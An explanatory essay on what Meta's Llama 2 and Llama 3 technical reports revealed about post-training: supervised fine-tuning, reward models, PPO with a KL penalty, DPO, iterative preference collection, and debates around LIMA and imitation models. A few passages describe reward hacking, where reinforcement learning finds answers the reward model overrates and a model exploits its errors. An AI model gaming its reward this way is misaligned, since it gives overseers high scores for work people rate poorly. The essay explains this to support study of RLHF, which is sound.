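# What Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 reports showed outside researchers about post-training

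## How a chat model is post-trained, and the two Meta reports

Llama is Meta's family of large language models. Meta released the Llama 2 models in July 2023 and the Llama 3 models between April and July 2024, and anyone who accepted its licence could download the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. Meta also published a long technical report on each generation: *Llama 2* by Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* by Meta's Llama Team (2024). Both give a detailed account of post-training, the stage of development that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

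Pretraining produces that raw predictor. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of a word) that actually comes next. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but answering a question is a different skill. Given the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence", a base model may well continue with a second exam question, since lists of exam questions are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) justified further training on the grounds that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced OpenAI's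 InstructGPT models and set out the classic three-step recipe, which they adapted from earlier work on summarising text.

### One prompt through the three steps

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Someone writes a good answer to the prompt about the sky, and the developers train the model to reproduce it, along with thousands of written answers to other prompts. They calculate the loss almost as they do in pretraining. For each token of the written answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a token given probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 and one given 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. Developers usually zero out the loss on the prompt, as Touvron and colleagues did, because they want the model to learn to produce answers.

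Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting written answers for SFT at 27,540. When they examined 180 examples by hand, they were surprised to find that the model's answers after SFT alone were often competitive with those their annotators had written, so they decided to put more of the annotation effort into comparisons. This makes sense because a person who can't write a better answer than the model can often still tell which of two answers is better.

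In the second step, the model generates at least two answers to the same prompt and a person judges between them. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the usual name for training on such judgements) gives two example answers to a prompt about the colour of the sky. One names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other attributes the colour to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first answer, which produces one preference comparison. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, while Meta's annotators on Llama 2 chose between two.

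A reward model is trained on a large number of these judgements to give any answer a single score. Developers build one by replacing the layer of a language model that outputs next-token probabilities with a layer that outputs one number. The annotators only chose between answers, so a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, is used to link scores to choices. It assigns each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is the strength of *i* divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, the probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

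Training then looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair this means minimising the ranking loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one. Suppose an untidy early version of the reward model gives the scattering answer 0.4 and the vague answer 1.2. The difference is −0.8, the sigmoid of that is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. In other words the model put only a 31% chance on the choice that the annotator made. The training step raises the score of the scattering answer and lowers the other. If the two scores end up swapped, the difference is +0.8, the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 69%, and the loss falls to 0.37. A model that scored both answers equally would sit in between, at 0.69.

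The calculation depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores before the next step so that the answers their annotators had written had an average score of zero.

For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to this loss. Annotators had rated how strongly they preferred the chosen answer on a four-point scale. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin from the score difference based on that rating, large for a clear preference and small for a near tie. With a margin of 0.5, for example, the score difference of 0.8 counts as 0.3 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.55, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The team found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs where one answer was plainly better. The Llama 3 team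 dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it brought diminishing improvements once there was more data.

The third step is reinforcement learning, which needs prompts but no further human labels. The model generates a complete answer to the sky prompt, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm makes answers that score better than expected more probable and those that score worse less probable. The standard algorithm in the early papers is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which takes small steps by removing any incentive to change an answer token's probability by more than a fixed proportion in one update. Touvron and colleagues set this limit at 20%. The process then repeats with new answers from the updated model. Sampling new answers for every iteration is slow. One iteration took about 330 seconds on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model,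 and Meta ran between 200 and 400 iterations for each model, so a PPO run at that size would have taken about 18 to 37 hours.

### Why the objective includes a penalty

PPO as OpenAI and Meta used it does not simply maximise the score. The quantity it maximises is the score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

$$\text{objective} = \text{score} - \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{current model} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

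$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, we sample many answers from the current model, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the current model than under the reference, and average the results. The constant $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference.

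As a made-up example, suppose the current model can give an answer with a score of 1.5 and a log ratio of 20, or a more familiar answer with a score of 1.2 and a log ratio of 5. A log ratio of 20 is less extreme than it looks, since a 200-token answer reaches it if each token has become about 10% more probable. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the scores after the penalty are 1.30 and 1.15, so training still favours the less familiar answer. With $\beta$ at 0.05, they are 0.50 and 0.95, so training favours the more familiar one. Touvron and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. These values suggest a fairly light penalty, but the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores, which the team rescaled for this reason.

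One reason for the penalty is that comparisons cover only a small part of what a model can do, and training it to raise its score can make it worse at the rest. Ouyang and colleagues saw their models get worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation during RLHF, even with a penalty. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO updates.

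The more serious reason is that the reward model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Some of the mismatch reflects disagreement among people (OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time), but some of it is the reward model's error. A search for high-scoring answers will find both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. If the search runs long enough, the overrated answers can predominate, and the model then gets high scores from the reward model but low ratings from people. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization. Touvron and colleagues said the penalty was meant to reduce it and to make training more stable.

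The penalty helps because a reward model's scores are most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, which came from models close to the reference. But keeping the model near those answers also limits how much it can improve. To go further, developers have to make the scores reliable on the improved model's answers, by collecting comparisons of those answers and training a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their second and third steps could be repeated in this way.

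### What Meta published

The Llama 2 report, by 68 authors from Meta's GenAI group, covers pretraining in about three pages and gives roughly twelve each to fine-tuning and safety. Hugo Touvron and colleagues explained this emphasis in the introduction. They wrote that companies tuned products such as ChatGPT heavily to human preferences, but that this step was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce, which held back outside research on alignment. They hoped their description would let others reproduce the process.

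Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Meta, 2023). Outsiders could download starting code and both base and chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The report also gives results for a 34-billion-parameter model, which Meta held back because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently (attack it in search of unsafe behaviour). The post-training recipe was interesting because the chat models came close to commercial ones. In Meta's own human evaluation, raters preferred the 70-billion chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called a tie on 31.5%, although the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

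Meta attached conditions to the Llama 2 weights. Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence. It quoted Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, who said that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system" but was much more open than earlier releases from industry. The licence on Meta's Hugging Face download page also barred users from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. This second condition was more awkward for researchers, because training one model on another model's answers was a cheap way to build an assistant.

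Meta's recipe departed from the three steps in several ways. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and produced five successive RLHF versions, collecting new comparisons along the way. Up to the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling, in which it sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward-model score. It added PPO after that.

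*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is dated 23 July 2024 and credited to the "Llama Team". An appendix lists the core contributors, who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration, and a second group who worked on it for at least a fifth. The report covers much more than the Llama 2 report, including the engineering of a pretraining run that used almost fifty times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, and early experiments with images, video and speech that Meta did not release at the time. Meta had released 8- and 70-billion-parameter models in April. In July it replaced them with upgraded versions called Llama 3.1 and added a 405-billion-parameter model. All the results in the report are for the Llama 3.1 models. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) also announced a licence change that let developers use the models' outputs to improve other models.

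For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled answers per prompt. It ran SFT on those answers and a large amount of other model-generated data. It then applied DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling in its loop. Meta went through this cycle six times.

The models in these reports are no longer among the leaders. A June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks the model 169th of the 248 that the research group tracks, down from second of 67 on release. But in July 2024, the Llama 3 report described how a company had trained a model near the front of the field, and the companies behind competing closed models had mostly not published such descriptions.

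OpenAI's paper of March 2022 had already made the basic pipeline public, so anything outsiders learned from Meta was about how the steps work at the scale of a commercial product: how many comparisons, how many repetitions, which algorithm, and how much of the data was still written by people. Meta's staff wrote both reports about their own work, and the company released the models without its preference data, so outsiders had to test the claims by other means. How far did Meta's practice differ from what researchers elsewhere had assumed, and what did those researchers change after reading the reports?

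## What outside researchers assumed before July 2023

In early 2023, people outside the large AI companies who wanted a standard recipe for RLHF mostly used the same few papers. Lambert later listed them in his newsletter Interconnects: OpenAI's papers on InstructGPT, summarisation and WebGPT (a model that answers questions by searching the web), DeepMind's paper on its Sparrow chatbot, and an April 2022 Anthropic paper. The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers cover general assistants and give most of the numbers, so they are the best guide to what an outsider could have known before Meta published.

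### The template from OpenAI and Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version of the method about a month after Ouyang and colleagues described OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers for SFT | 12,725 prompts | None |
| Preference data | 33,207 prompts, with 4 to 9 ranked answers each | About 162,000 comparisons: 118,000 on helpfulness, 44,000 on harmfulness |
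| Reward model | One, with 6 billion parameters | One, with up to 52 billion parameters, for both kinds of comparison |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO on 31,144 prompts | PPO on about 506,000 prompts, of which a model wrote 369,000 |
| Repetition | Some comparisons used answers from PPO models | New models roughly every week for about five weeks |

The preference figures are hard to compare because the teams counted different things. OpenAI's rankings amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but comparisons within one ranking overlap heavily. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two answers at each turn, about four times per conversation, so their 162,000 choices come from roughly 40,000 conversations.

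Anthropic had no SFT stage in OpenAI's sense. Bai and colleagues first used context distillation, training the model to behave as it would with a set of example dialogues in its prompt, and then moved to reinforcement learning.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the learning algorithm one score to maximise, but they handled safety differently. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. Anthropic collected harmfulness comparisons separately from its helpfulness comparisons, by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model and then pick the *more* harmful of two answers. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues avoided this by training a single reward model on both kinds, and found that larger models performed better on the mixture.

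Bai and colleagues also tested whether comparisons of a better model's answers were more useful. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, all of answers from the initial model. They trained another on the same number, split evenly between answers from the initial model, answers that an early reward model had picked (usually from 16 samples), and answers from the weekly RLHF models. After PPO with identical settings, crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant from the mixed data. This is decent evidence, though it doesn't isolate the effect of repeated rounds of RLHF, since a third of the mixed data came from the picked answers. They also warned that their crowdworkers had probably got better at the job as the project went on.

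The idea of running repeated rounds of RLHF was public more than a year before the Llama 2 report. Lambert traces it to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper from December 2022, but Bai and colleagues had already described it that April. Outside researchers lacked a way to do it. In 2024, Lambert wrote that the open community had still largely not reproduced iterative RLHF.

He says he repeated the same rule of thumb many times, which was about 10,000 high-quality instructions and 100,000 preferences. The first number is close to OpenAI's 12,725 prompts and the second to Anthropic's 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, but OpenAI had far more comparisons and Anthropic had no written answers. The rule was an order-of-magnitude estimate, and no experiment behind it showed that 100,000 preferences were enough or that 500,000 would have been more than needed.

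### The case for a thousand good examples

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued in *LIMA* that most of the usual post-training process was unnecessary. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They were testing what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

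They chose the examples carefully. Four hundred were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The team wrote the other 200 themselves. They kept the prompts varied and the answers uniform in style. They took only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of a certain length and dropped any in the first person. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples, with ChatGPT as the grader.

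In the main evaluation, crowdworkers compared LIMA's answer with a rival model's on 300 prompts and either picked the better one or called a tie. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's answer was as good or better in 46% of cases against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model that the team trained on the 52,000 model-written examples in Stanford's Alpaca dataset.

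LIMA's result was impressive for 1,000 examples, but it is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems. DaVinci003 and LIMA came from different base models, so LIMA's win could as easily reflect a better base model as a weakness in RLHF. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which was to apply RLHF to the same LLaMA model with a large preference dataset. The test prompts also weren't fully independent of the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they acknowledged significant contact between the people who wrote test prompts and those who wrote training prompts.

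LIMA's thousand examples contained about as much text as InstructGPT's demonstration data, in far fewer and longer pieces. The averages in the LIMA paper add up to about 685,000 tokens of answers, and the wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens each. OpenAI's contractors wrote answers averaging 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, or roughly 620,000 tokens across the training and validation sets. The comparison is approximate because the two companies split text into tokens differently.

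LIMA was weakest on safety. Its training set contained 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a harmful request. When Zhou and colleagues tried 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA answered 80% of them safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. That is acceptable for a research demonstration, but such a model would be hard to release to the public.

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) raised a more general problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which examined the related practice of training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna had been trained this way, and Alpaca had been trained on answers from an earlier OpenAI model. The UC Berkeley team trained its own imitation models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. About 70 crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated some 70% of the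 imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Gudibande and colleagues then ran the same models on standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and coding. More imitation data did little to improve the scores and sometimes lowered them. Narrow training was an exception, since fine-tuning a model on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, raised its score on that test towards ChatGPT's. The team concluded that imitation models pick up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its factual accuracy, and that crowdworkers who lack expertise or time may miss the errors.

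This weakens LIMA's evidence, since Zhou and colleagues relied on the same kind of quick human judgement. The hypothesis still stands, and is arguably stronger, because if cheap fine-tuning adds style but hardly any knowledge, the knowledge must come from elsewhere, most likely pretraining. The Berkeley team advised open developers to build better base models. Anyone who read both papers in June 2023 could reasonably have concluded that post-training was a minor stage.

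Most of LIMA's authors worked at Meta, and two of them, Yuning Mao and Puxin Xu, also co-wrote the Llama 2 report with Touvron and colleagues, so it would be wrong to treat LIMA as an outside view that Meta later corrected. Meta's own researchers seem to have disagreed, or at least to have been pursuing both papers' ideas at once. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still presents LIMA's lesson to students as sound advice about data.

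### Beliefs, defaults and unknown quantities

When people say that Meta's reports overturned an assumption, the word can refer to three different things.

Some assumptions from this period were written down and argued for. The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is the clearest example. Evidence can count against it because it came with stated predictions.

An assumption can also be a default that people adopt because the previous paper did, such as training on a single round of preference data. *Life after DPO*, the slides for a Stanford lecture (Lambert, 2024), lists StableVicuna, from spring 2023, as the first open RLHF model. Its developers ran PPO with preference data that other groups, including Anthropic, had collected and published. A developer working from a fixed dataset can't do a second round, which needs people to compare the new model's answers. Nobody argued that one round was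 enough, and the only experiment in the template papers suggested that it wasn't. Using PPO and a single reward model were also defaults, even though DeepMind had used more than one reward model for Sparrow.

On some questions, outside researchers had no settled view to overturn. The best example is how many comparisons to collect. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each doubling of the data gave roughly the same gain. That curve has no natural stopping point, so researchers couldn't use it to decide how much data to buy. It was also unclear why RLHF worked at all. When people asked Lambert, his answer until the summer of 2023 was "no one knows", as he wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works*.

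Stated beliefs are the rarest of these because they take the most work. To form a belief about a default setting, a team has to test it against an alternative, which is expensive with human preference data. A methods section only has to report the settings used, and it can justify them by citing an earlier paper. Bai and colleagues were unusually frank about this. They wrote that there was no good reason to use the reward model's score directly as the reward, and that they did so because earlier work had. They also suspected that their KL penalty, which they had set very low, might be unnecessary.

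Besides money, another obstacle was reluctance to annotate data. On 24 July 2023, six days after Meta released Llama 2, Lambert and Dmitry Ustalov of the data-labelling company Toloka taught a tutorial on RLHF at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Ustalov recalled in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: When the Math Ain't Enough* that everyone in the room wanted to do RLHF, but only five or perhaps ten people raised a hand when asked who wanted to annotate the data.

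Most of the assumptions that Meta could have changed were practices researchers followed by default or gaps in what they knew. Meta could give them a reason to drop a default, or publish a number that nobody outside the AI companies had. Either could matter a great deal in practice, but usually no earlier paper had made a claim that Meta's report could disprove.

### Four tests of influence

A 2024 paper may match something Meta did without having been influenced by Meta. Four tests help separate influence from coincidence.

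Meta's report can only have influenced work that came after it. The field moved so fast in 2023 that several practices people now associate with Llama were in use before Meta described them.

The researchers should also give the report as their reason. A citation alone is weak evidence, because people who use the Llama 2 weights tend to cite the report whatever they think of its recipe.

Copying a specific detail of Llama 2's method is better evidence that a group read the Llama 2 report than starting to collect preferences, since a group that does the latter may only have heard of ChatGPT. For example, a group that adds Llama 2's margin to its reward model's loss has very probably read the report.

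Finally, nothing else should explain the change better. Four rivals come up again and again:

- ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made nearly everyone interested in RLHF. In Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a podcast interview, Lambert said there had been some uncertainty earlier in 2023 about whether RLHF would matter, and that the Llama 2 report read as the work of "skeptical and surprised" language researchers. It is tempting to credit Meta with settling the question, but he added that the outcome was no great surprise because recent models were still using it.
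- The DPO paper of 29 May 2023 gave researchers a simpler algorithm two months before Llama 2.
- GPT-4 made preference labels cheap. Zhou and colleagues found that it agreed with crowdworkers 78% of the time, against 82% between crowdworkers, so a group with no annotation budget had a good reason to use model-written labels whatever Meta published.
- DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, drew attention to RLVR, in which a program checks the answers. It could explain many of the changes in post-training research after that date.

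Lambert's account of the standard recipe is a fairly clear case of the Llama 3 report's influence. He wrote the Interconnects post after the report came out, when ChatGPT was more than a year and a half old and DeepSeek-R1 did not yet exist. He named the report as a main reason for thinking that there was a new default, and described the older papers as antiquated in the style and scale of their data. He also adopted the report's specifics, including the six rounds and the simple loop that ended in DPO. The DPO paper could explain his choice of algorithm but not the rounds. Meta shares the credit, because Lambert also pointed to reports from Nvidia, on its Nemotron model, and from Apple. The reports changed his description of good practice, which is easier to change than what academic groups can afford to do.

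Meta's influence on the spread of DPO is much more doubtful, because the early adopters were using the method before Meta published the Llama 3 report in July 2024. Lambert's lecture slides from two months earlier already describe Zephyr, which he calls the first DPO model to make a splash, and Tülu 2, which took the method to 70 billion parameters. A later paper that uses DPO might well cite Llama 3, but the method was already common by then, and it was attractive because it was simple to implement. Any influence at this point more likely ran from outside researchers to Meta, except where a paper copied one of Meta's own changes to DPO.

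## Collecting preferences in repeated rounds

Bai and colleagues showed in 2022 that comparisons of newer models' answers produced a better assistant, but they left open how much data to buy and how often to retrain. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told Latent Space in July 2024 that Meta's team had "no idea" whether it needed 100,000 annotations, a million or ten million, because nobody had published the details.

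### The weekly cycle

Touvron and colleagues described a loop that runs as follows:

1. An annotator writes a prompt, either to open a conversation or to continue one.
2. Two variants of the chat model answer it. Meta also varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, to make the answers more diverse.
3. The annotator picks an answer and rates it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".
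4. Meta receives the comparisons in weekly batches and retrains the reward model on the enlarged dataset.
5. Meta trains a new chat model against the new reward model.
6. The new chat model starts answering the annotators' prompts, and the cycle begins again.

Meta received 14 weekly batches of preference data and trained five RLHF versions. When annotators compared responses from the newest model and its predecessor, their choices also gave Meta a win rate between the two on new prompts, without extra annotation. The team used this to check that the new model hadn't got worse.

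The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 because Meta took on more annotators and they worked faster with practice. The last three batches make up 45% of the total. The models were improving over the same weeks, so the dataset leans heavily towards answers from later models. Meta also deliberately moved annotators from fairly simple prompts to more complex ones, and the average example (the conversation so far plus one answer) grew from 547 tokens to 1,008.

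### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns only from the kinds of answers that people compared. Suppose the first chat model is often vague about why the sky is blue, and annotators consistently prefer the answers that mention scattering. The reward model learns to give a high score to any answer that mentions scattering, which works well until the chat model mentions it every time. Now one answer correctly says that short wavelengths scatter more and another says the reverse, but few of the old comparisons involved that difference. The reward model is still as accurate as before on the old answers, but it is unreliable on the new ones. It may score both highly, in which case further training does nothing to remove the error.

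Touvron and colleagues warned that accuracy "can quickly degrade" in this way, citing an earlier paper by Scialom in support, and said it was important to collect comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new iteration of tuning. They published curves showing reward-model accuracy rising as the weekly data accumulated, but those curves can't separate the effect of fresher data from the effect of more data. One could test this directly by freezing a reward model after an early batch and measuring its accuracy on pairs from each later batch. The best published evidence for the value of fresh comparisons is still the experiment by Bai and colleagues, which held the amount of data fixed.

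There are also practical reasons for working in rounds. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that annotation companies deliver data in batches anyway, and that several small training runs are less risky than waiting for all the data and training once. So a company's use of five or six rounds doesn't show that it needed that many.

### What the annotators produced

The table compares Meta's data with the two sets that Anthropic had made public, as Touvron and colleagues counted them, and with Llama 3.

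| | Anthropic, helpful | Anthropic, harmless | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 122,387 | 43,966 | 1,418,091 | Not given |
| Average turns per conversation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average tokens per example | 252 | 153 | 799 | 1,042 |
| Average tokens per answer | 88 | 46 | 234 | 284 |

Meta had about eight and a half times as many comparisons as the two Anthropic sets combined, and the answers being compared were several times as long. It also had 51 comparisons for each of its 27,540 written answers. Touvron and colleagues listed one public dataset of similar size, with 1,038,480 comparisons, but its creators derived those from votes on Stack Exchange posts. Meta first trained its reward models on public data like this while it was still collecting its own, and it kept using the public data afterward, having seen no harm from it.

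On the day Llama 2 came out, Lambert called the section on preference data "all fairly expected" and the scale "insane". That seems right. Each part of the procedure had a precedent, but outsiders could now see that a company would buy far more than Anthropic's 160,000 or so comparisons. Touvron and colleagues reported that accuracy was still rising with more data after 1.4 million comparisons. A year later, Latent Space's host asked Scialom whether he now had a better idea of how much data was enough. He said no, only that "it's not plateauing yet".

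The reward models trained on all this were not very accurate overall. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, and broke down the results by how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen answer:

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness reward model, helpfulness pairs | Safety reward model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
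| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models did little better on near-ties than a coin flip, which would score 50%. The averages also show that clear preferences were fairly rare. For the helpfulness average to be as low as 63.2%, at most a third of the pairs could have been "significantly better", even if all the others were near-ties. The same calculation for safety gives at most a quarter.

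Near-ties also became much more common over the 14 batches, since annotators were choosing between two increasingly good answers. Touvron and colleagues argued that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model. This is reasonable early on, because confusing two almost equal answers does little harm, but it's less reassuring later, when most of what remains to be learnt is small differences. Meta also bought the most comparisons in the later batches, when they were less informative.

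### What Llama 3 changed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, the team collected new comparisons and new SFT data, some of it sampled from the latest models. The two models answering a prompt could now have been trained differently, so one might be better at code, for instance. About 82% of the comparisons were general English, 7% were coding, 6% reasoning and tool use, and 5% multilingual. After each round, the team made the prompts harder and aimed them at areas where the model lagged.

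The Llama 3 team trained only on pairs that the annotator had rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest. For Llama 2, Meta seems to have kept at least some near-ties, since its margin table gives them a margin of zero. Discarding near-ties meant that Meta paid for many labels it didn't use, but the accuracy figures above make the decision easy to defend, because pairs that annotators are unsure about add mostly noise.

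After choosing, annotators could also improve the better answer, either by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. This ranked the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, which gave three ordered pairs instead of the usual one. Scialom explained the purpose to Latent Space with an example from coding. If both answers are bad, picking the less bad one doesn't help much, so the annotator corrects it and the model gets an example of an answer it wasn't producing by itself.

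The team also used model averaging. At each of the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, it trained several models on different versions of the data or with different settings, such as learning rates, and then took the mean of each parameter across the models. If three runs end with a given parameter at 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26, the averaged model has 0.23. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging can work when the runs share a starting point and stay close to it, because errors peculiar to one run partly cancel out. The team described the method in one sentence and did not report how much it helped, and Lambert put it among the small refinements outside the main loop.

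### Can a model outdo its annotators?

Touvron and colleagues ended with a bolder claim about what all these comparisons achieve. They wrote that language models already surpass human annotators at some tasks, and that their superior writing is "fundamentally driven by RLHF". Their argument depends on four premises:

- A model trained by SFT copies its annotators' bad answers along with the good ones, and it can't write better than the best annotator.
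- People can judge answers that they couldn't have written. Scialom's example is a haiku about language models: he says he is terrible at writing one, but he can tell which of two he prefers.
- The reward model learns from these judgements to give bad answers low scores, so reinforcement learning makes them rare.
- The model sometimes samples an answer that no annotator would have written. If annotators prefer it, training makes answers like it more common.

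If all of these hold, a model can write better than any of the people who trained it. Lambert thought this was the first paper to state explicitly that RLHF raises a model's ceiling, while other groups had tended to present it as a tool for style or safety. In September 2023, the host of the Super Data Science Podcast introduced Scialom in the episode *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* by saying that RLHF takes a model from roughly average human answers to excellent and often superhuman ones.

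The premise that copying can make a model only as good as its most skilled annotators fits awkwardly with Meta's own observations. In the team's check of 180 examples, a model fine-tuned only with SFT often gave answers as good as the annotators', and Scialom later told Latent Space that the model was better "most of the time". If imitation can at most bring a model level with its annotators, some of that quality must have come from elsewhere, most likely from pretraining, where the model had seen a great deal of writing better than theirs. The premise could still hold, because the check compared the model with ordinary annotators rather than the most skilled ones. Even so, a model can write better than its typical annotator without RLHF.

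The claim that people can judge what they can't write is convincing for poems but less so for facts. Gudibande and colleagues had just found that crowdworkers could miss factual errors in confident, well-organised answers. In Meta's human evaluation of helpfulness, agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest when the two models were close in quality. For safety ratings of Llama 2-Chat, it averaged 0.92. Meta also partly conceded the limits of comparison by having annotators edit answers for Llama 3, since comparing answers can only find a good one if the model produces it.

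To show that RLHF removes bad answers, Touvron and colleagues plotted the reward scores of successive models, and the low-scoring answers gradually disappeared. This is weak evidence, because training was designed to raise those scores, and the plot would look much the same if the model had learnt to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To guard against this, the team compared the reward scores with human ratings on a seven-point scale and found that they rose together. It also looked for divergence from a second reward model, trained on public data, and found none.

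Still, the measured improvement was smaller when the judge was more independent. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both safety and helpfulness after the third RLHF version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Meta's human raters gave it a win rate of about 53%, excluding ties. The human evaluation used different prompts, so the gap between 60% and 53% is only a rough comparison. Beating ChatGPT also doesn't show that a model writes better than its annotators, which would take a blind comparison between the final model's answers and the annotators' best.

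The biggest gap in the evidence is that Meta didn't report how well a model would have performed if the preference budget had been spent on written answers instead. Touvron and colleagues called reinforcement learning highly effective given its "cost and time effectiveness", but they compared a model trained on 27,540 written answers with models that were also trained on 1.4 million comparisons. If a written answer costs ten times as much as a comparison, the preference budget would have paid for about 140,000 more written answers, five times as many as Meta had in total. I suspect a model trained on all of those answers would still have been worse than Llama 2-Chat, since a model can't learn from SFT data which of its own answers to avoid, but the report doesn't establish this.

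### "100% to RLHF"

The most quoted endorsement of preference data differs slightly from the original remark. In August 2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Scialom would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. In the interview, the host passed on a question from Lambert about how much of the improvement in post-training Scialom attributed to RLHF and how much to instruction fine-tuning, and how he prioritised the two. Scialom checked that the question was about the two kinds of annotation and replied, "So 100% to RLHF."

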